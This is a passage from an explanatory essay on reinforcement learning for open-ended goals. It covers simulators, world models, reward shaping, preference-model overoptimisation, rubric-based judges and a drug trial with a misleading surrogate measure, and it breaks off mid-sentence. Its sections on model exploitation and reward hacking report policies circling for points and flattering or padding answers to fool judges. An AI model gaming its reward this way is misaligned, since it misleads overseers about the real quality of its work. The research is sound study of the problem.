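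Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate, as in chess, and wicked if its feedback is missing or misleading. Founding a company is often wicked, since a founder who expects a product to fail may spend little on it and so cause the failure. For a reinforcement learner in the founder's position, the low reward would confirm the wrong belief that the product was bound to fail.

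### How do founders learn from so few companies?

One objection is that people seem to learn from very few attempts. Investors and employees often value the judgment of someone who has started three or four companies, which is far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning usually needs.

The final results alone can't explain much of that judgment. Suppose a founder starts four companies, each with a 10% chance of success. Each result carries at most 0.47 bits of information on average, so all four carry less than 2 bits, the most that two yes-or-no answers can carry.

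Most of the learning therefore has to come from elsewhere. Over several years, a founder sees which customers complain, which employees leave and what happens after a price rise. Each observation can correct the founder's beliefs about how customers or employees behave, whether or not the company survives. A founder can also reason about causes, and might conclude that the product was good but the sales team started too late. Founders also usually start with some knowledge, from working in other companies and hearing how others failed.

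A policy gradient method that rewards only the final result doesn't directly use the information an attempt produces along the way, which may fill thousands of pages. Some game-playing systems, such as EfficientZero, do learn from this information by predicting the next situation.

The example of founders therefore weakens the argument that a small number of attempts makes a goal hard to learn, but founders still need feedback. A founder who draws the wrong lesson from a failure may get no chance to discover the mistake, and one who succeeds by luck may repeat a bad decision in the next company.

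### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think machines can learn from the world in a similar way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that agents trained in games did not progress to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They argue that agents can now do so because they have broad knowledge from language models and can already use computers and other tools.

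Their proposal addresses several of the obstacles. An agent would learn continuously from one *stream* of experience lasting months or years, instead of from separate short attempts. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and adjust its advice. The agent wouldn't need to reset the world, because it would carry on from wherever it was.

Silver and Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. Today, a human expert often judges whether an agent's plan looks good before anyone has tried it, which limits the agent to strategies the expert can appreciate. Grounded rewards could instead use signals such as profit, exam results, energy use, error rates and heart rate. A person's report of whether a cake tasted good also counts, because the person has eaten it.

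One proposal for handling the lack of an agreed score is to let each user set the goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward. The user would occasionally say whether they were satisfied, and the network would adjust the combination. The system could then learn mostly from measurements, with a small amount of human feedback to direct it.

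The agent would also learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions. It could use the model to compare plans before trying any of them, and improve it whenever a prediction turned out wrong. The agent would then learn something every day, even if the final goal were years away.

Some commercial systems already learn from live feedback. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers as they type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its reward depends on how the programmer responds to each suggestion. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. If requests arrive evenly, each update can draw on about 25 to 33 million requests, close to the number of games AlphaZero played to learn shogi.

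The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful in a tool that interrupts people. Cursor has since applied similar training to its coding agent, with a new version every five hours.

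The ride company Lyft faced a harder problem, because sending a driver to one passenger changes which drivers are free for the next. Behdin and colleagues describe a system Lyft introduced in 2021 that keeps learning from the outcomes of its matches. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods and comparing the results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

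These results show that reinforcement learning can work in a changing world without resets. But Lyft's system and Cursor Tab both resemble games in that they get quick feedback on each decision and make many attempts. Lyft's system makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, and Cursor Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Cursor Tab also treats each suggestion as a separate one-step task, so it doesn't have to assign credit across a long chain of actions.

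Silver and Sutton's more ambitious examples lack these advantages. One is an agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded according to measured carbon dioxide levels. The measurements are accurate, but one agent's effect on them would be tiny compared with everything else that changes the atmosphere. An effect one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many observations to detect, so the agent might never learn which of its actions had helped. Exam results would be a much better reward for an agent that teaches Spanish, because they arrive within months and depend heavily on the teaching.

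A long stream provides many more observations, but not necessarily more final results. A shop's weekly sales give its owner 52 figures a year, and a world model could learn a lot from them about prices and customers, but the owner will still find out only once whether the business lasts ten years. Behdin and colleagues argue strongly for systems that never stop learning, but only for settings with a reward signal that people can trust. An agent with no reward at all has nothing to learn from, but they suggest that one whose reward comes very late may still learn from differences in value between the situations it passes through.

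## Can simulation supply the missing attempts?

A learner that can't make enough attempts in the real world can sometimes make them in a *simulator*, a computer copy of the part of the world that matters for the task. Thousands of copies can run at once, every attempt can start from the same point, and a crash harms nobody. A chess simulator can be perfect because the rules define the game completely. A simulator of anything physical or social is only approximate, so a policy that works in it may fail in the real world. Researchers call moving a policy from a simulator to the real world *sim-to-real transfer*.

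### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

The researchers could not model the cube's friction and springiness accurately, so they used *domain randomisation*, varying the simulator's properties from one attempt to the next. For example, they changed the cube's size, the strength of gravity, and the lighting in the images that trained the vision system. A policy that works in many versions of the simulator is more likely to work in the real world. Training began with a single version, and a program widened the range of each property as the policy improved. Learning was much slower when the researchers used wide ranges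 from the start.

Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, gathered over several months. The best policy then had ten attempts on a real hand, each requiring 43 successful moves in a row. It averaged 26.8 moves, got at least halfway in six attempts and finished in two. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles too, it got halfway twice and never finished.

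A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, shows how little a simulated score can reveal. The maximum was 50 positions in a row:

| How the simulator varied | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

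The first policy did slightly better than the second in simulation but far worse on the real hand. Ranges chosen by people had worked in OpenAI's earlier research, after months of adjustment to one particular robot. When the team reran that older policy on its updated equipment, the average fell from 18.8 positions to 4.0.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target.

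Training ran 5,000 copies of a physics simulator for one to three days, or 14 to 41 years of computing time. The simulated plasma time was probably far shorter, because the physics takes a lot of calculation. The simulator also supplied a score at every step, because it computes the plasma's exact shape. On the real machine, people have to infer the shape from magnetic measurements.

The network then controlled the real tokamak without any further training. In the main test it completed every stage, with a typical error of 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and about 0.5% in its current. The researchers had considered errors of 2 cm and 3% reasonable targets. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the chamber for the full 0.2 seconds of the test.

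This success depended on people who knew where the simulator was wrong. Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated attempt and applied a large penalty whenever the plasma entered a region that the equations described badly. The real power supplies could also get stuck at zero when a current changed direction, so the researchers discouraged currents near zero. Some quantities still settled slightly off target.

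### Robots since 2025

The control system of Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, learned only in simulation, and a separate safety layer overrides any movement that would cause a collision, according to Geekweek's *Robot ogrywa ludzi w ping-ponga. 10 razy szybszy od mistrzów dyscypliny*. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. In December, an improved version beat three of four new opponents, including one of two professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that it beat professionals again in March 2026.

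Handling varied objects is harder to simulate because so much depends on contact. With ordinary randomisation, a policy in *DexSim2Real* (2026) stacked objects 88.5% of the time in simulation and 58.3% in reality. A new method, which uses a large pre-trained model to adjust the randomisation, narrowed the gap by raising the rates to 93.1% in simulation and 85.7% in reality. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) reports 17 successful grasps in 25 real attempts with a robot arm and hand combination that its original simulated policy had never trained on.

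Simulators can also produce demonstrations for supervised learning. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot trained on simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of its real tasks, compared with 46.7% for one trained on the same number of real demonstrations. When the researchers moved the robot, table or objects, a simulated set eight times as large (800 examples against 100) raised success from 23% to 69%. Part of that gain comes from the larger number of examples, but a simulator makes it easy to produce more examples in more settings. Real data still helps. In *DEXTERA* (2026), policies trained on simulated data alone succeeded 16–37% of the time, which rose to 56–68% after the researchers added a limited number of real demonstrations.

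Simulators are also getting easier to build. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's account of its own tools, describes AI agents that set up and calibrate a simulator in which a robot arm then learns to swap network cables through reinforcement learning.

Some robots now need few enough attempts to learn without a simulator. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 real-world attempts. The starting rate matters because a robot that already succeeds 30% of the time gets useful feedback almost immediately. The system also had a model that estimated progress during each attempt, and people sometimes helped the robot explore.

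*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot that improved at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, in tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It started from a model trained on many other robots' data, and its training combined demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by a human operator:

1. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
2. It labels each recorded action as good or bad, according to whether the action improved the outlook by more than a set amount. Human corrections always count as good.
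3. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, with the label as an extra input.
4. On the next attempts, the researchers set the label to "good", so the policy favours the better actions.

Training more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. At ten minutes each, 200 attempts at such a task would take one robot about 33 hours.

### Practising inside a learned model

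A world model is a neural network that learns to simulate an environment. A policy can practise on its predictions instead of in a hand-written simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to 1990 and credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with first making it work at scale from images, in 2018.

The best-known line of world models is Dreamer, and its standard challenge is finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, because they have to gather materials and make a series of tools first. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, which learned to do it from scratch. Three things happen side by side during training:

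1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it sees, does and earns.
2. The world model learns to compress each image into a short code, and to predict the next code and reward from the action.
3. Starting from stored situations, the policy acts for 16 steps inside the model. A critic estimates the reward beyond that point, and both learn from the imagined result.

Sixteen steps cover only 0.8 seconds of play, so the critic has to propagate the value of the diamond back through the rest of the game.

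Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to play without practising in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first used recordings of people playing to train it to predict the game and imitate the players. They then trained it by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real experience | 100 million steps, or about 58 days, of its own play | 2,541 hours, or about 106 days, of human play |
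| Practice in the real game | All 58 days | None |
| Result | Every trained agent found a diamond during training | The finished agent found one in 0.7% of hour-long games |

The two results measure different things, and DreamerV3 could also break blocks more easily. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, but no agent had previously done so by learning from recordings alone. Practice inside the model helped most with the hardest steps. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for diamonds, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an imitation-only agent built on a large pre-trained model.

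Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the models' predictions. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, but only 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add buildings that nobody had built. However, the Dreamer 4 model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with two later designs in the Dreamer family, TWISTER and R2I, which handle past events differently. NVIDIA trained DreamDojo, a world model for robots, on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people and then adapted it to particular robots. Its predictions stay stable for over a minute, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

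### How errors grow with the horizon

A standard result called the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits how wrong a simulator can be about a policy. It makes these assumptions:

- The simulator and the real world have the same situations, actions and rewards, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation and action.
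- For every situation and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next situations is off by at most ε.

If V is the average total reward of a policy over H steps, then

$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

To see why, imagine running the policy in both worlds side by side. At each step, the two runs separate with a probability of at most ε. By step t, the probability that they have separated is at most (t − 1)ε, and from then on the simulator may be wrong by a whole point per step. Adding up 0, ε, 2ε and so on to (H − 1)ε gives the bound. With an error of one in a thousand per step, it looks like this:

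| Steps | Highest possible reward | Largest gap between simulation and reality | Gap as a share of the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 100 | 4.95 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | No useful limit | – |

If the only reward is for success at the end, the gap grows in proportion to H instead. A success rate measured in simulation could then be wrong by about 10 percentage points after 100 steps. Choosing the policy that scores best in the simulator can double the loss, because that policy's score may be too high and the score of the truly best policy too low.

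This is a worst case, and errors do less harm in many physical tasks. The fusion controller made thousands of decisions in a single test and still worked. It measured the plasma before each decision, so it could correct small errors before they built up. When a business plan's results take a year to arrive, there are far fewer chances to correct it.

### Why training finds the flaws

The lemma assumes that the error is small everywhere. A learned model is accurate mainly in situations like those in its data, but training pushes the policy toward the situations that score highest, including those where the score is high only because the model is wrong. If a simulated foot can sink into the floor and spring back out, a policy rewarded for speed may well learn to run that way.

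Suppose someone tests 1,000 plans, all worth zero, in a simulator whose estimates are typically off by 1 point in either direction. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3.2 points, entirely because of error. Testing more plans will tend to raise the highest estimate, even if every plan is still worth zero. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this problem *model exploitation*. Flawed scores cause the same problem even when the attempts are real.

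Developers have several ways to discourage a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, so a trick that works in only some of them earns less reward on average. Dreamer 4 penalises the policy for moving far from human play. Its world model also learns from ordinary recordings, without the extra successful ones used to train the policy, because too many successes would make its predictions too optimistic. World-VLA-Loop adds the improved policy's attempts to the world model's training data because, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains, a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy reaches.

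### Simulated customers and companies

Developers have built similar practice worlds for language-model agents. TheAgentCompany imitates a small software firm, with websites, files and colleagues played by language models. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight, and a program checks whether the agent left the records in the right state.

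*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested how realistic such customers are by comparing 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench. The simulators were easier to deal with, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The program's pass-or-fail score was unrelated to how good people thought the service was, so a more realistic simulated customer would fix only part of the problem.

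Similar weaknesses appeared in 2025 when Anthropic let a Claude model run a small, real store in its San Francisco office. The store lost money in its first trial, partly because customers talked the model into discounts, but the best models of that time had made a profit on average in Vending-Bench. The comparison is loose because the models and conditions differed, and more capable models may bargain better.

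Language models may be able to simulate people well enough to supply the missing attempts. They have learned from an enormous record of how people argue, buy, complain and change their minds, so they may already contain much of the knowledge a simulated society needs. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's survey answers. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later.

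Training requires a more reliable simulator than prediction does. A simulated customer could answer most questions realistically and still accept one kind of bad excuse that real customers would reject. A survey might never reveal this flaw, but an agent practising on that customer millions of times would probably find it and learn to use the excuse.

### What a simulator has to contain

An agent can learn from a simulator only the causes and effects that the simulator already contains. For robots and plasmas, physicists know most of them. The unknowns are largely numbers, such as the friction of a surface, and domain randomisation can cover a range of values for each. But randomisation can't add a cause that nobody thought to include. If a drug damages the liver through a process that biologists haven't discovered, a simulated patient won't show the damage, however widely the simulator varies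 everything else.

Known laws also let a simulator go beyond past experience. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from records of earlier experiments, but these held little or no data on new plasma shapes. The equations still applied to those shapes. A learned model has no such equations. When Hafner and colleagues trained a world model without any video of the Nether, a separate region of Minecraft, it predicted that region poorly. It did much better when trained with video of the Nether, even without a record of the players' actions there, because it could apply what it had learned about actions elsewhere.

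In markets, politics and unexplored science, we often have neither the laws nor the observations needed to build an accurate simulator. Records of past sales can't show how people will react to a product unlike any before it, and competitors may respond to a successful strategy in ways they never have before. Even small errors can add up over a long series of decisions. If a company's success depended on 1,000 decisions in a row, a simulator would need an error below about one in 10,000 per decision to guarantee that its estimate of the success rate was accurate to within 10 percentage points.

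Simulation can still help with parts of such a goal. A founder's AI agent could practise sales calls on simulated customers, then make a few hundred real calls and use the results to correct the simulator. A few real demonstrations improved the robots in *DEXTERA* in a similar way. Real calls give feedback within days, whereas the company's survival takes years to measure.

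## Can a substitute score replace a goal that is hard to measure?

A *substitute score*, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that trainers reward in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, an agent that makes sales calls could earn a reward for every sale, years before anyone knows whether the company will last. A good proxy is available early, is easy to compute and gives credit for partial progress, unlike open-world goals. But training raises the score, which doesn't always improve the result.

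### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, is safe in this respect, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. The score Φ(s) is called the *potential* of situation s. Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

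because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that depends on nothing but the starting point. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose a maze has its exit four squares from the start. Reaching the exit earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and later rewards are not discounted. The trainer sets the potential to minus the number of squares to the exit, ignoring walls, so a step closer earns an extra point and a step away loses one.

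| Route | Steps | Original total | Extra reward | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 4 | 6 | +4 | 10 |
| Around a wall | 6 | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Into a dead end three squares deep, back, then straight to the exit | 10 | 0 | +4 | 4 |

The gaps between the routes are unchanged, but the learner now gets feedback at every step. If the trainer instead gave 3 points for each step closer and deducted nothing extra for steps away, each round trip between two squares would earn 3 points and lose 2. An agent could collect more by pacing forever than by leaving. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a real case from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

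Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that is neither a difference of potentials nor a rescaling of the original reward can change the best policy in some task. A trainer who wants to use such a reward safely has to know more about the task.

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, though a rough estimate can also help. In the maze, the ideal potential is 10 minus the number of steps still needed, except at the exit, where it is zero. Every correct step then scores 0 and every step away from the exit scores −2, so the learner can judge an action immediately.

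For a company, the ideal potential would be its chance of lasting ten years from each possible position. To write it down, someone would have to know how much a new customer, a lawsuit or a departing engineer changes that chance, which is most of what the learner was supposed to find out.

The theorem also assumes that attempts run to their end. If training cuts an attempt off after one year, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear, and the agent earns reward for reaching a position the trainer rated highly. In the maze, an agent stopped after two steps would score equally well on the right path and in a dead end that points toward the exit. A wrong potential does no lasting harm when the agent keeps getting final results that correct it, but open-world goals provide few final results.

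*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive a potential from a sentence describing the goal, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A model trained on images and text compares the sentence with a simulated robot's camera view. On images from successful attempts, the potential rose from one stage to the next 72% of the time. Adding this signal to hand-written rewards made learning faster. However, the method also adds a bonus just for being near the goal, so the theorem no longer applies. It also needs a goal that a camera can recognise, such as an open drawer. A research direction that will succeed in ten years may look just like one that won't.

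### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of a substitute score. It involved an agent trained on the points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

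DeepMind (2020) uses the theorem to explain the failure. The points for hitting targets are not differences of potentials, so they changed the best policy. With a potential-based reward, returning to the same situation would have cancelled the reward the boat had collected since it was last there.

If the agent had searched less thoroughly, the fault in the score might have gone unnoticed. An agent that never found the lagoon would have collected its points by driving around the course, and the score would have looked like a good measure of racing. Hand-chosen rewards can work, as OpenAI Five's did, but only if they still match the goal after extensive training to maximize them.

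### How true quality rises and then falls

Many tasks don't even have a faulty points counter. Nobody can write a program that recognises a helpful answer, so developers train one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses and a *preference model*, also called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score r, and the standard formula turns the difference into a probability:

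$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that people prefer it. The policy then trains on these scores, which cost far less than asking people to judge every attempt.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises such a score too hard. This required far more judgments of true quality than people could supply, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they trained policies on a small model's scores and checked the results against the gold model.

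They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the preference model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it looks like this:

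| KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The policy's training score kept rising long after true quality had started to fall, so a trainer who watched only that score would have seen no sign of the decline.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It followed a similar curve, R = d(α − βd). They worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

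Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus noise that varies as much as quality does, choosing responses that score two points higher still raises quality by one point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the preference model's data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

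Larger preference models and more comparisons made the problem milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models hardly did better than chance. Collecting new comparisons also helps, because they cover the responses the policy now gives. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new preference model each time, adds βd log k to the true score. At the peak in the table, four rounds would add about 2.5 points. This remedy requires getting new judgments quickly, which is easy for chatbot answers but hard for results that take ten years to appear.

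Later work extends the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate preference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

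$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the trainer allows, σ is the spread in quality between responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given question. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The limit also gives a rule for when to stop. K should grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

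In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of truth, the best achievable quality closely followed the predicted square root of log M. These experiments involved only choosing among existing responses or reweighting them, so they don't show whether the result holds when a policy trains on the scores.

### Rubrics and model judges

A preference model gives one number and no reasons. Developers increasingly write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check each response against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions:

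1. A stronger model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. It marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These carry weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model being trained writes 16 responses.
4. A judge model scores them, and GRPO compares the scores within the group.

The judge can check each criterion separately, and the reward is then the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. A response that meets one essential criterion, meets one of two important ones and avoids the only pitfall scores 2.6/3.3, or 0.79. Results were slightly better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

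They tested the approach on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
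| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model scores highly. But training with rubrics also raised accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, which have definite answers, by up to 7% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which a mixture of rubric scores and checkable answers worked better than either alone.

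### What policies learn to do to a judge

A policy that raises its score without doing the task better is *reward hacking*. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. Every 20 updates, a stronger model from another developer, at 20 times the price, graded the same responses to questions from a different dataset.

For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Excessive generosity alone can't explain why the training judge's score rose while the stronger judge's fell, because a judge that was only too generous would have given higher marks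 throughout.

The policy was learning cheap patterns that satisfied many criteria at once. An answer that always opens with a tidy bulleted summary, for example, can pass "well-organized" on every question. Other studies list similar tricks:

- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) found judges giving high marks for empty assurances and general safety advice when the required content was missing altogether.

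Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Late in training, this increased the average score given by the stronger judge by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. Quality still fell after its peak, but more slowly.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier models. Developers of larger models know the problem, and DeepSeek kept neural judges out of R1-Zero's training because of it. Many have since returned to judges because much useful work has no verifier. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics with the policy itself as the judge, and that Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament. A more capable model may judge better,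 but it may also be better at finding the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves could stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate the score.

### Can a judge match the answer key?

Researchers can check a judge's accuracy on mathematics problems by hiding the correct answers from the judge and using them only for checking. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,584 problems, changing only the source of the reward. Their judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters built by their own company, estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They *calibrated* it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, which means adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right.

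| Source of reward | Accuracy on new problems after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of similar size | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The control with random rewards shows that the gain came from the content of the reward. The lead over the ordinary judge is no larger than the random variation expected in a single run.

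The researchers then trained for 50 updates on only the 1,758 problems that the model had failed in at least five of eight attempts. The model scored 75.3% after training with the answer key and 74.1% after training with the judge. This gap is also within the noise, but a plausible reason for it is that the judge had become overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when only 17% were. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0.

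Combining the answer key with the judge did at least as well. The judge gave failed attempts credit for the steps before their first error, and accuracy reached 75.7%. Between 42% and 51% of groups in that run contained no correct answer, so the model would have learned nothing from them with the answer key alone.

The judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy during the 100 updates on the full set. That is encouraging, but 100 updates may be too few to reveal reward hacking, since the medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* improved for about 240 updates before it declined. The judge was also about 15 times larger than the model it trained, and could probably solve many of the problems itself.

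A judge is less reliable when it can't work out the answer by reading. Only 74% of the computer programs that one judge rated above 0.9 were correct, because it read the code without running it. A judge of business plans also has to rely on reading, and nobody can run a plan to check its rating.

### Drugs that improved the wrong measurement

A substitute score can fail even when no learner is searching for its flaws, as an example from medicine shows. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have many extra heartbeats, and doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried a drug. The 1,727 whose extra beats it suppressed, all successes by the substitute score, were then randomly assigned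 to a real drug or a placebo.

The organisers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after following patients for an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on those drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra heartbeats predict death, but that did not mean suppressing them would prevent it. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way, and the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), could not establish how. It also found no difference between the groups in several other warning signs, including fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks. Doctors who tracked all of those measures but did not count deaths would have missed the danger.

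### When an early measure can be trusted

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for early measures in 1989. Once we know the measure, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome:

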